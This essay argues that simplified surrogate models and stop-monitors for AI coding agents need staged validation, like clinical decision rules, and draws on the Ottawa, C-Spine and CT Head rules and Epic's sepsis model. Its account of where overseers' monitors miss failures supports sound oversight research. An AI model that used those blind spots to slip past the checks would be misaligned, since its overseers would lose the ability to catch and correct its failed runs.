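# Validating simplified models of AI agent behaviour before overseers rely on them

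## What a behavioural surrogate is and how medicine tests a prediction rule

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that completes a task through a series of actions, such as opening files, running commands or searching the web. The result of each action affects the next. The record of inputs, actions and results from one run is called a trace. An overseer is the person or automatic system that decides whether to let the agent continue, stop it or step in. Traces can run to hundreds of steps, more than most human overseers can read as they appear, so some rely on a behavioural surrogate, a simpler model that predicts what the agent will do or how its run will end. Doctors have long used similar simplified predictors, called clinical decision rules, and medical researchers have worked out in some detail what evidence should support a rule before anyone acts on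 it.

In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate for a coding agent. The agent runs on a small language model, Ministral 3 8B, and tries to fix real software faults from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The surrogate consists of seven short rules. One holds when at least two tool calls failed in the first 20 steps and only a few test commands have failed. Another holds when the agent had made fewer than three edits as of eight steps ago. A third holds when at least two of the latest five steps both repeated an action and failed.

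The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step of the run by e^(λX) / (1 − p + p·e^λ). Here X is 1 if any of the seven rules holds at that step and 0 if none does, p is 0.78 and λ is about 0.33. A step on which a rule holds raises the score by about 6.5%, and any other step cuts it by about 23%, so at least one rule must hold on more than roughly four steps in five for the score to grow over the run. The monitor stops the run when the score reaches 100. Chen and colleagues allow no stop before step 50, but the score cannot reach 100 before step 73, even if a rule holds on every step.

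They learned the rules from 180 runs and tested them on 120 others, of which 98 failed. The monitor stopped 29 of the failures and 3 of the 22 successes, and saved 34% of the tokens (the units of text that a language model processes and its operator pays for). The success rate rose from 18.3% of all runs to 21.6% of the runs that were not stopped, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19. Two of the stopped runs had identical scores up to step 73, when the monitor stopped them both. In one, the agent kept retrying an edit whose target text did not exist. In the other, the agent had changed the right sort of setting by step 19 and would have succeeded.

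*Failure as a Process* (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble didn't appear until about step 16. This delay explains the interest in surrogates that can work from the first steps of a run.

Chen and colleagues' monitor predicts an outcome. Other surrogates predict the next action. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes state machines, maps of which kind of step follows which, that researchers extract from recorded runs and use to forecast both the next step and failure. A surrogate can also replace the agent outright. People who simulate large populations of language-model agents save money by training small neural networks to make the decisions instead, and *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) cites one such system, Light Society, whose developers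 tried every mixture from no substitutes to nothing but substitutes in a network of 10,000 agents. (Medicine's "surrogate endpoint", a measurement such as blood pressure that stands in for an outcome such as stroke, is a different idea.)

How much a mistake matters depends on how the surrogate is used. After a wrong forecast of the next action, the real agent still acts, and the surrogate makes its next forecast from the true trace. A surrogate that replaces the agent works in a closed loop, where its actions change the inputs it later receives, so an early mistake can carry forward. An outcome predictor does not affect later inputs until somebody acts on its alarm.

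### Clinical decision rules and their stages

*Users' Guides to the Medical Literature* (McGinn, Guyatt and colleagues, 2000) defines a clinical decision rule as a tool that quantifies how much a patient's history, examination and basic laboratory results each contribute to a diagnosis, a prognosis or the likely response to treatment. A typical rule predicts nausea after surgery. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) lists its weights: 1.27 for female sex, 0.65 for a history of such nausea or of motion sickness, 0.72 for not smoking and 0.78 for opioids after the operation. The doctor starts with a constant, the intercept, adds the weights that apply to the patient, and converts the total from log-odds to a probability. Female sex multiplies the odds of nausea by e^1.27, or about 3.6.

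A rule like this gives the doctor a probability and leaves the decision to them. A directive rule specifies what to do for each result, such as whether to X-ray an ankle. Chen and colleagues' monitor is directive because a score of 100 ends the run.

In derivation, researchers build a rule from a first set of patients with known outcomes. The rule will nearly always perform better on those patients than on anyone else, because the researchers fitted it to them. They can estimate the difference by cross-validation, in which they test the rule on each fifth of the data after fitting it on the other four fifths, but Cowley and colleagues insist that no such internal check replaces testing on new patients. External validation tests the finished rule, without refitting its weights, on patients who were not in the derivation data, whether they come from the same hospital in a later period or from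 somewhere else. Impact analysis then compares decisions and outcomes with and without the rule in use.

Validation and impact analysis can each be narrow (one setting) or broad (varied settings). That gives five levels of evidence, which Cowley and colleagues adapt from earlier work by Reilly and Evans. The last column below applies the scheme to AI agents.

| Evidence | What researchers have shown | What a clinician may do | Proposed counterpart for an overseer |
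|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | The rule fits the patients it came from | Nothing yet in actual care | Study the surrogate, but do not act on it |
| Narrow validation | The fixed rule predicts well for new patients in one setting | Use it cautiously for similar patients | Consult it cautiously for the same model version, tools and type of task |
| Broad validation | It predicts well across varied settings | Trust the predictions, though not yet the benefit of acting on them | Trust the predictions across the combinations tested |
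| Narrow impact analysis | Using the rule improves decisions in one setting | Let it inform decisions, cautiously, in similar settings | Let alarms stop or redirect runs in that combination |
| Broad impact analysis | Using it improves decisions in varied settings | Use it widely and expect patients to benefit | Let alarms act across the combinations tested |

Researchers disagree about how much evidence a rule needs before clinicians use it. McGinn and colleagues thought the rules most suitable for implementation were those that had held up in a new clinical setting. Six years later Reilly and Evans, in *Translating clinical research into clinical practice* (2006), argued that without impact analysis clinicians cannot know whether using a rule helps or harms, and Cowley and colleagues agree. The stricter view looks right. Cowley and colleagues cite a review of 18 impact studies of primary-care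 rules in which only 10 showed a better main outcome than usual care, even though researchers had thought all of those rules worth studying. The reviewers warned that the studies were few and their quality unclear. Trials of rules from emergency departments provide fuller evidence.

Papers number the stages differently, so it is safer to refer to them by name. Level 1 is the top grade for McGinn and colleagues and the bottom one for Cowley and colleagues. *Systematic review of risk assessment tools for post-discharge mortality among children* uses a scale on which level 1 requires a completed impact analysis.

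Most rules never get past the early stages of testing. Of 101 rules for children in another review that Cowley and colleagues cite, 17% had narrow validation, 8% had broad validation and none had an impact analysis. Wallace, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *Framework for the impact analysis and implementation of Clinical Prediction Rules (CPRs)*, saw the same pattern and urged researchers to put less effort into deriving new rules and more into testing and implementing existing ones. Stiell and Wells, in *Methodologic Standards for the Development of Clinical Decision Rules in Emergency Medicine*, would first ask whether practice needs the rule or whether somebody merely had a convenient set of data. The same question applies to models of agent behaviour, because public collections of agent traces are very convenient data.

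Even a validation study can overstate how well a rule performs. *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation* (Ban, Emparanza and colleagues, 2016) compared 287 validation studies using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among patients with the condition divided by the odds among patients without it. Studies that applied the rule only after the outcome was known produced ratios 2.2 times as large as other studies did. Studies with fewer than 100 patients with the outcome, or fewer than 100 without it, produced ratios 1.9 times as large. Narrow validation produced ratios 1.8 times as large, but the interval ran from 0.8 to 4.4, so it is unclear whether narrow validation raises or lowers the ratio.

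### From patients to agent runs

Applying these stages to AI surrogates is a proposal, not an adopted standard. The medical roles correspond reasonably well to those in AI oversight. The patient becomes one run of an agent, the clinician becomes the overseer, and the hospital becomes the combination of model version, tools and tasks. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) already uses "setting" for a language model together with the software framework that runs it. Tasks belong in the combination too, since a surrogate that predicts an agent well when it fixes software faults may be useless when the same agent books travel.

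Transportability is whether a rule's performance holds outside the conditions in which it was developed. Cowley and colleagues distinguish validation in a later period at the same hospital, at a different hospital, and on very different patients. The nearest equivalents for an agent are later runs in the same setting, a different model or set of tools, and a different type of task. Success in a later period is weak evidence that a rule will generalise, and success on very different patients is the strongest. Calibration drift is the gradual loss of agreement between predicted and observed risks as cases, practice or the predicted system change. For an agent, this loss may be sudden, because the developer can replace the model overnight.

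By these standards, Chen and colleagues' monitor is at the derivation stage. They split one benchmark at random, so the test runs came from the same agent, tools and type of task as the training runs. Ban and colleagues class that design as internal validation. Chen and colleagues also prove mathematical limits on the rate of false stops, but they assume that future successes resemble past successes and future failures resemble past failures, which is what external validation checks. The search had plenty of room to overfit, because it picked ten conditions from 5,356 candidates using 180 runs. A common but contested rule of thumb for medical regression models is to have ten outcome events per candidate predictor, which would allow 18 candidates even if every run counted as an event. The monitor wrongly stopped three of the 22 successful runs in the test set, which is compatible with a true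 false-stop rate from about 3% to 35%.

The monitor may still be a good one. Cowley and colleagues say that people can "arguably" use an unvalidated rule in the one setting it was made for. A company that runs one agent on one type of task could claim that exception until it next updates the model.

The analogy with medicine is imperfect, mostly in ways that help AI researchers. They can run an agent on the same task many times and compare successful attempts with failed ones, which is impossible with a patient. Impact analysis is also easier. Medical trials tend to randomise whole hospitals, because a doctor who has learned a rule may go on applying it to patients who are supposed to be treated without it. An automatic overseer has no such memory unless somebody builds one in, so researchers can switch the surrogate on and off from run to run. However, when the overseer stops a run, researchers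 can't see how it would have ended. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using recordings of completed runs.

### Fidelity, discrimination and calibration

Fidelity is how often a surrogate's predictions match what the agent does. It is the natural measure for next-action surrogates, but it is easy to inflate. If an agent reads a file on 70% of its steps, a surrogate that always predicts "read a file" has a fidelity of 70%. The same problem arises when predicting outcomes. If every run that Chen and colleagues' monitor leaves alone counts as a predicted success, the monitor is correct on 48 of the 120 test runs. A rule that always predicts failure is correct on 98, but it would stop every run.

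Sensitivity is the share of failures that raise an alarm, which for this monitor is 29 of 98, or 30%. Specificity is the share of successes that do not raise one, which is 19 of 22, or 86%. Both depend on the threshold the designer chooses, and a lower threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases that have the outcome above those that do not, and measuring it does not require choosing a threshold. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a surrogate with an AUROC of 0.94 on simulated telecom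 customer service and 0.80 on a software agent, both from complete traces.

A score can reach a high AUROC just by separating hard tasks from easy ones. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, imagine an agent that succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A score based only on whether the task is hard reaches an AUROC of 0.90, yet it does no better than chance at distinguishing two attempts at the same task. Shi and Assunção found a similar pattern in 3,492 recorded runs by seven models. Among the 2,840 runs still going at step 20, a score that ignored the run and counted how many other models had failed the same task reached 0.92, while surrogates that read the trace reached about 0.62. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, early predictions scored near 0.50. A score that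 reflects only task difficulty can help an overseer decide which tasks to hand to a person, but not whether a particular attempt has gone wrong.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the runs with a predicted 20% risk of failure, about 20% should fail. Suppose a surrogate predicts a 5% risk of failure for each of 800 runs and a 60% risk for each of another 200, and 80 runs in each group fail. It predicted 40 + 120 = 160 failures and 160 occurred, so the average is right, but the predictions for both groups are wrong because the observed failure rates were 10% and 40%. Three common summaries of calibration give different results for this example.

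- The calibration intercept is the constant that researchers must add to every prediction, on the log-odds scale, to make the average risk correct. The ideal is 0, and here it is 0.
- The calibration slope is the coefficient from a regression of the actual outcomes on the predicted log-odds. The ideal is 1. Here it is about 0.53, and a slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, the usual mark of overfitting.
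- Expected calibration error sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap between predicted and observed frequency in each, and averages the gaps by the number of cases. Here that is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08.

The AUROC in this example is 0.68. If the developer relabels the groups 10% and 40%, calibration becomes perfect but the AUROC stays the same, because the ranking does not change. Cowley and colleagues write that researchers can repair a medical rule's poor calibration without changing its discrimination, but that a rule that cannot discriminate has little use. Similarly, a surrogate that gives every run the average failure rate has an expected calibration error of zero but does not help the overseer choose which run to look at.

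### Why the failure rate matters

An overseer who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be right. That depends on how often runs fail, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. With sensitivity s, specificity c and failure rate π, the share of alarms that are right is sπ / (sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)).

A surrogate with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would be better than anything Chen and colleagues achieved, but most of its alarms would still be false if failures were rare. If 10% of 1,000 runs fail, it flags 90 of the 100 failures and 90 of the 900 successes, so half of its 180 alarms are right. If 1% fail, it flags 9 of the 10 failures and 99 of the 990 successes, so only 9 of its 108 alarms, or about 8%, are right.

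Real failure rates vary at least this much. In Chen and colleagues' test set, 82% of runs failed. There, 29 of the monitor's 32 stops (91%) were right, but stopping runs at random would have been right 82% of the time. Only 28% of Shi and Assunção's runs failed. If the monitor kept the same sensitivity and specificity on those runs, which is a generous assumption, about 46% of its stops would be right.

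Agents also improve, and a surrogate's alarms then become less reliable even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If an alarm is right half the time when the agent's failure rate is 10%, it will be wrong eleven times out of twelve after an update cuts that rate to 1%. Such an alarm may still be worth having. Decision curve analysis, which Cowley and colleagues recommend for medical rules, weighs the harm of false alarms against the benefit of true ones. By this measure, the alarm is worth using if catching one failure is worth more than eleven needless interruptions. That is probably true when the interruption is a ten-second look at a trace before the agent deletes a database, but probably not when it means killing a run that has already used an hour of computing.

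## Three emergency-department rules taken through every stage

Ian Stiell, who co-wrote the methodological standards mentioned above, led a group of Canadian researchers that built three rules for emergency departments and took each from derivation to a test in working hospitals. All three help doctors decide whether an injured patient can safely go without imaging. The Ottawa Ankle Rules cover X-rays of the ankle and foot, the Canadian C-Spine Rule covers imaging of the neck (cervical spine), and the Canadian CT Head Rule covers CT scans of the head.

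The developers wanted each rule to catch practically every serious injury, so they accepted many false alarms. A needless neck X-ray adds a little expense, some radiation and a longer wait, whereas a missed neck fracture can leave someone paralysed. False alarms also do less damage here than when a monitor stops an AI agent. Doctors were already imaging most of these patients, so a false alarm usually leads to a scan the patient would have had anyway. The benefit comes from negative results, which let the doctor skip the scan.

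### The Ottawa Ankle Rules

These rules predict whether an injured ankle or foot has a fracture that needs treatment. A patient with pain around the ankle bones needs an X-ray only if pressing on the back edge or tip of either bone hurts, or if the patient could not take four steps just after the injury and still cannot in the emergency department. For pain in the middle of the foot, the doctor instead presses on the base of the fifth metatarsal (outer edge) and the navicular (inner side), and applies the same walking test.

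In *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use of five validated imaging decision rules* (2024), Kharel, Zadro and colleagues put the sensitivity of the ankle rules at 99.4% and reviewed attempts to get doctors to use them. In a 1995 before-and-after study by Stiell's group, the share of patients who had an X-ray fell from 83% to 61%. In a randomised trial in Paris two years later, it fell from 98% to 76% at the hospitals that taught the rules and stayed at 99% at the others.

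Other attempts failed to reduce X-rays. Three successive campaigns at hospitals in Edmonton did not change X-ray rates. At an urgent-care centre in Boston, on-screen reminders raised recorded use of the ankle rules from 62% to 93% of patients, but ankle X-rays also rose, from 49% to 64%. So even for a rule this accurate, the benefit depends on how a hospital introduces it.

### The Canadian C-Spine Rule

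With the C-Spine Rule, a doctor works through three questions to predict whether an alert, stable adult with a blow to the head or neck has a clinically important neck injury, meaning one that needs surgery, a brace or a rigid collar. Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues estimated in *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol* (2007) that Canadian emergency departments see 185,000 such patients a year. Only 0.9% have a fracture, but many lie strapped to a board for hours until an X-ray clears them.

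1. Is the patient 65 or older, is there tingling or numbness in the arms or legs, or was the accident of a dangerous kind, such as a dive, a high-speed crash or a fall from at least three feet? If any of these holds, order imaging.
2. Is there a sign that makes it safe to test how the neck moves? Any one will do: a simple rear-end collision, sitting up in the department, having walked at any time since the accident, neck pain that came on late, or no tenderness along the midline of the neck. If there is none, order imaging.
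3. Can the patient turn their head 45 degrees to the left and to the right? If so, they need no imaging.

For the derivation, doctors examined 8,924 patients and recorded 20 standard findings for each before any X-ray. The researchers kept a finding only if it was associated with injury and two doctors examining the same patient tended to agree on it. *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics* gives the threshold for agreement as a kappa above 0.6, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers combined the remaining findings by recursive partitioning, which repeatedly splits patients by one finding at a time into groups of higher and lower risk. Twenty candidate findings for 151 injuries is slightly more than the rule of thumb of ten events per candidate allows, but the risk of overfitting is far lower than in Chen and colleagues'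 search.

On those same patients, the rule flagged all 151 important injuries and had a specificity of 42.5%. It would have cleared about 3,730 people and sent about 5,190 for imaging. Only 2.9% of those sent for imaging had an important injury, but the rule would still have reduced the imaging rate from 76.5% to 58.2%.

The validation study covered 8,283 new patients at nine hospitals. The 394 doctors applied the rule to each patient but still ordered X-rays by their own judgement, so the study measured the rule's accuracy without changing patients' care. The rule flagged 161 of 162 important injuries, a sensitivity of 99.4%, with a specificity of 45.1%. On the same patients, the American NEXUS criteria had a sensitivity of 90.7% and a specificity of 36.8%, though the C-Spine Rule had the advantage of being tested by its own developers. Following the C-Spine Rule strictly would have meant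 imaging 55.9% of patients.

These figures leave out 845 patients, about a tenth of the total, because their doctors never tested their neck movement. Seven of them had important injuries. If doctors had sent all seven home without imaging, sensitivity would have dropped to 95%. That is a worst case, since a doctor too nervous to let a patient turn their head will probably order the X-ray.

Stiell and colleagues gave several reasons for still running a trial. A broken neck is much more serious than a broken ankle, so doctors might not trust a rule to exclude it. The validation study had already found problems with compliance and interpretation. The 55.9% was only a potential rate, and nobody knew how much of the reduction would be achieved in a busy department.

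### Why the trial randomised hospitals

A cluster-randomised trial assigns whole groups of patients at random. Here each group was everyone with a possible neck injure who came to one of 12 hospitals. One reason to randomise hospitals is that a doctor cannot unlearn a rule between one patient and the next. Another is that much of what the researchers wanted to test acts on a whole department. The doctors at each of the six intervention hospitals agreed to a policy of following the rule. They got articles, pocket cards, posters and a one-hour teaching session, and the radiology department would not process a request until the doctor had ticked the rule's criteria or given a reason for overriding it. The six control hospitals got none of this, and Stiell, Clement and colleagues (2009) report in *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* that the doctors there did not know they were in a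 study.

The price of this design is that thousands of patients supply much less evidence than their number suggests, because patients at one hospital share its doctors and its habits. The researchers therefore matched the hospitals in pairs by type and by how often they ordered imaging, assigned one of each pair to the rule by lot, and compared the changes within pairs. In their protocol they worked out how many pairs they needed:

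k = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0066 / 0.114² ≈ 4.0

The first bracket sets the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The figure 0.0066 is the expected variance of the difference between two paired hospitals, and 0.114 is the smallest fall in the imaging rate they thought worth detecting (11.4 percentage points). A correction of 7/5 for the small number of pairs raises the answer to 5.6, so they recruited six pairs, or 12 hospitals. They estimated that about 96% of the variance came from differences between hospitals, so enrolling more patients at the same 12 would have added very little, and one unusual hospital can sway the result.

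The trial included 11,824 patients from the year before the rule's introduction and the year after it. Imaging fell from 61.7% to 53.3% of patients at the intervention hospitals and rose from 52.8% to 58.9% at the control hospitals, a difference of 14.5 points between the two changes (P<0.001). The intervention hospitals had started higher, so part of their fall could be a drift back towards the average. That can't fully explain the result, because the rate fell at all six of them and rose at all six controls. The researchers then withdrew the teaching and the reminders and kept measuring imaging for another year without telling the hospitals. The rate that year was 53.1% at the intervention hospitals and 61.7% at the controls.

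The researchers checked return visits and neurosurgery records and found no important neck injury that any hospital had missed. In the year of use, the rule flagged all 23 injuries for which they had a usable form. With so few injuries, the interval for sensitivity runs from 85% to 100%, so most of the evidence for safety still comes from the earlier studies. "Benefit" here means only fewer images with no detected harm. The researchers had also planned to measure time in the department, patient satisfaction and cost, but their funder cut the budget.

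### The Canadian CT Head Rule

The head rule applies to patients aged 16 or over with a minor head injury, defined as a blow followed by loss of consciousness, amnesia or disorientation in someone who scores at least 13 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures alertness from 3 to 15. It excludes people who take the blood-thinner warfarin or have a bleeding disorder. The patient needs a CT scan if any of seven items is present. The first five predict a need for brain surgery, and the last two predict a brain injury visible on the scan.

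- A score below 15 on the Glasgow scale two hours after the injury
- A suspected open or depressed skull fracture
- Any sign of a fracture at the base of the skull, such as blood behind the eardrum
- Two or more episodes of vomiting
- Age 65 or over
- Amnesia for at least the 30 minutes before the impact
- A dangerous accident, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or a fall from at least three feet

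The head rule needs high sensitivity for much the same reason as the neck rule. Over 90% of these scans show no important injury, but a few patients who seem well are bleeding inside the skull and will die without an operation. As Stiell, Clement and colleagues (2010) report in *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule*, they had earlier derived the rule on 3,121 patients and validated it on another 2,707, in whom its sensitivity was 100% (interval 91% to 100%). Following the rule strictly would have meant scanning 62.4% of the validation patients. On these results, the head rule looked as ready for use as the neck rule.

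They tested the rule at the same 12 hospitals, in the same period and with the same kind of teaching, posters and compulsory form. Among 4,531 patients, scanning rose from 62.8% to 76.2% at the intervention hospitals and from 67.5% to 74.1% at the control hospitals. The increase was 6.6 points larger where doctors had the rule, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The rule flagged all 88 important brain injuries among patients with a usable form, and no hospital in either arm missed one.

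Stiell and colleagues offered many possible explanations. CT scanners had become easier to access, and in a crowded department it can be quicker to scan a patient and send them home than to examine them thoroughly. Some doctors regarded a scan as the local standard of care, or wanted a record of even trivial injuries. Many felt they could bypass the form without consequences. The researchers also thought their inexpensive methods of persuasion might have been too weak to change this decision.

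Their most telling explanation is the low starting rate. They had planned for hospitals that scanned 80% of these patients, but the intervention hospitals were already scanning only 62.8%. Strict use of the rule would have produced almost exactly that rate, so it could have prevented very few scans. The forms support this explanation. Doctors ordered 1,166 scans for 1,531 patients, 141 of them after recording that the rule was negative. Without those 141, the rate would have been 67%, still above the starting rate. The true figure for strict use is probably somewhat lower, because doctors did not complete the form for 257 scans and often recorded a dangerous accident when there had not been one.

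### What separated the two rules

| | C-Spine Rule | CT Head Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest safe imaging rate, from validation | 55.9% | 62.4% |
| Intervention hospitals, before and after | 61.7% → 53.3% | 62.8% → 76.2% |
| Control hospitals, before and after | 52.8% → 58.9% | 67.5% → 74.1% |
| Comparison between arms | P<0.001 | p = 0.16 |
| Important injuries flagged during the trial | 23 of 23 | 88 of 88 |
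| Requests with the form completed | 85.7% | 78.0% |
| Forms on which the doctor read the rule correctly | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Imaging ordered despite a negative result | 40 of 1,672 (2.4%) | 141 of 909 (15.5%) |

Doctors understood the two rules about equally well, but they overrode a negative result from the head rule more than six times as often as one from the neck rule. That and the lack of room for improvement are the clearest differences between the trials.

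Curran, Brehaut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the Canadian adult CT head rule trial*, interviewed eight doctors from the intervention hospitals to find out why. Seven thought the evidence for the head rule was strong, but four said they relied on their own judgement when unsure, five mentioned how easy it was to get a scan, and five said a patient's anxiety could sway them. Interviews with eight volunteers looking back several years can suggest reasons but can't establish how common they were. Earlier surveys of doctors had not revealed the problem. In the protocol for the neck trial, Stiell and colleagues cite one in which 98% of Canadian emergency doctors said they would consider using a neck rule, and *Adherence to the Canadian CT Head Rule* cites another in which 97% said the same about a head rule.

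Studies showed that both rules were accurate but showed a benefit for only one. Somebody who had read only the validation studies could not have told which rule would reduce imaging, and an overseer who has only a surrogate's accuracy figures is in the same position. A month spent counting scans at the 12 hospitals would have been more informative. Stiell and Wells advise asking first whether practice needs the rule, which can be tested numerically by comparing what people do now with what they would do if they followed the rule exactly.

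### The argument for dropping the head rule

In *We should stop using the Canadian CT head rule*, Morgenstern (2023) argues that doctors should have abandoned the rule as soon as the trial came out. He says the trial tested the rule under the best conditions, with teaching, reminders and departments that had helped to develop it, and scanning still went up. Some doctors at the control hospitals probably knew the rule and used it, which would have hidden part of any harm. He also argues that doctors weren't missing injuries, so they had no need for a highly sensitive rule.

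Doctors working without the rule, either before it was introduced or at the control hospitals, treated 170 patients with important brain injuries, and the researchers found no missed cases. The true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%, but that leaves very little for the rule to improve except the number of scans.

The suggestion of harm is much weaker, because it comes largely from one hospital. In four of the six pairs, the intervention hospital's scanning rate rose by only 0.4 to 4.1 points more than its partner's. In the fifth, the intervention hospital, Royal Columbian, went from 72% to 95% while its partner fell from 43% to 38%. In the sixth, the control hospital, Surrey Memorial, went from 22% to 60%, a much larger rise than its partner's. The average change slightly favours the rule if the fifth pair is left out, and counts clearly against it if the sixth is left out. The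 hospitals were also poorly matched, often with quite different scanning habits from the start. Kingston General, for example, began at 36% and its partner in Ottawa at 78%.

Defenders can add that the trial tested how the rule was introduced as well as the rule itself, and that other ways of introducing it have worked better. *Implementation of the Canadian CT Head Rule* (2018) covers 44,947 visits to 13 emergency departments in Southern California, where leaders endorsed the rule, taught it and built it into the ordering software. Scanning fell by 5.3 percentage points, and a larger share of scans found an injury. The study had no control group, so something else may have caused the fall. A general decline in scanning is unlikely to be the cause, because Yee reports in *CT use in the emergency department has increased more than 2-fold* that head scans in American emergency departments roughly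 doubled between 2007 and 2022.

The randomised evidence is less favourable to the rules. *Decision support for computed tomography in the emergency department* (2021) describes a trial in Calgary that randomised individual doctors. Half got a pop-up version of the head rule and half got a similar tool for blood clots in the lung, so each half served as the control group for the other. Kharel and colleagues report that scanning for head injury fell from 41.5% to 39.8% among the doctors with the head rule and from 42.9% to 42.7% among the rest, so the trial detected no effect. Doctors could ignore the pop-up, and mostly did. Weak implementation may well explain the result, but after two such trials it is up to the rule's defenders to show that a strong implementation exists.

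Morgenstern also complains that doctors now apply the rule to people it was never meant for. It covers only patients who lost consciousness, lost memory or were disoriented. Doctors who forget this apply the age item to everyone, so every person over 65 who falls gets a scan. There is some evidence that restoring the entry conditions helps. In *Impact of the Canadian CT head rule*, an audit of care-home residents who had fallen, scanning dropped from 57.0% to 37.3% after one hospital added a simplified version of those conditions to the rule.

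However, not all scanning outside those conditions is wasteful. *Applying the Canadian Head CT Criteria to Older Adults* (Kerr, Chown and colleagues, 2026) followed 4,303 people aged 65 or over. It found clinically important bleeding in the skull in 7.7% of those who met the entry conditions, 2.5% of those who had hit their head but did not meet them, and 0.8% of those who had not hit their head. The rate was 7.6% among patients who had hit their head but for whom nobody could establish whether they had blacked out or become confused, about the same as in the group the rule was built for. About 60% of these patients had dementia. Treating a missing answer as a "no" would have put them in the lower-risk group that did not meet the conditions.

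Morgenstern is right that the trials give hospitals no reason to expect fewer scans from adopting the head rule, and Kerr and colleagues' figures support him on people who clearly did not hit their head. But the claim that nobody should use the rule goes further than the evidence. A department that scans nearly all its patients with minor head injuries has room to cut back, which the Canadian hospitals lacked. A negative result also gives well-tested support to a doctor already inclined to skip a scan.

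## Hospital prediction models in new places and later years

Stiell's group tested its three rules for years before asking hospitals to rely on them. In contrast, hundreds of hospitals were already using the Epic Sepsis Model when outside researchers published a thorough test of it in 2021. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, had released the model in 2018.

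Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and one in three patients who die in an American hospital has it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't recognise sepsis while it is developing. The model uses data already in the hospital record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 for every patient every 15 minutes. An alert appears when the score crosses a threshold that the hospital sets.

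### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic developed the first version of its sepsis prediction model, a logistic regression, using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. The company put the model's AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan then checked the model's scores for 38,455 past stays by 27,697 patients at their own hospital. They defined sepsis by criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), Epic's definition relied instead on treatment and care. By the Michigan definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

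The model's AUROC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, which was within Epic's recommended range, it raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports a 12% chance that a flagged patient had sepsis, so staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they looked only at the first alert for each. Doctors had already begun treating many of the cases the model flagged. It caught only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had missed, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

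In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich reports Epic's reply. The company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one. It said hospitals need to tune the model before switching it on. It also said the model would probably have helped the 183 patients.

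The argument about the threshold is weak. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. The argument about tuning is stronger, because Epic's next version let hospitals fit the model to their own patients and performed much better.

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled three studies of version 1, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an AUROC of 0.65. The heterogeneity index, the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, was 99.7%. With that much real variation, the average is a poor guide to the AUROC at any particular hospital.

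### Version 2

Epic released the second version in 2022. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones. A hospital can train it on its own records. As of August 2025, Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations with a total of 731 hospitals on version 2, and more than 100 organisations still on version 1.

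Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 2 at four health systems just after each had switched it on. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in and around Boston. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the model without local training at three other hospitals in the Boston area. The two Boston teams used silent mode, which stores the scores without showing them to clinicians.

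| Study | Version and training | AUROC per stay | Sensitivity | Share of flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 | Version 1 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues | Version 2, trained locally | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | Version 2, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Version 2, no local training | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

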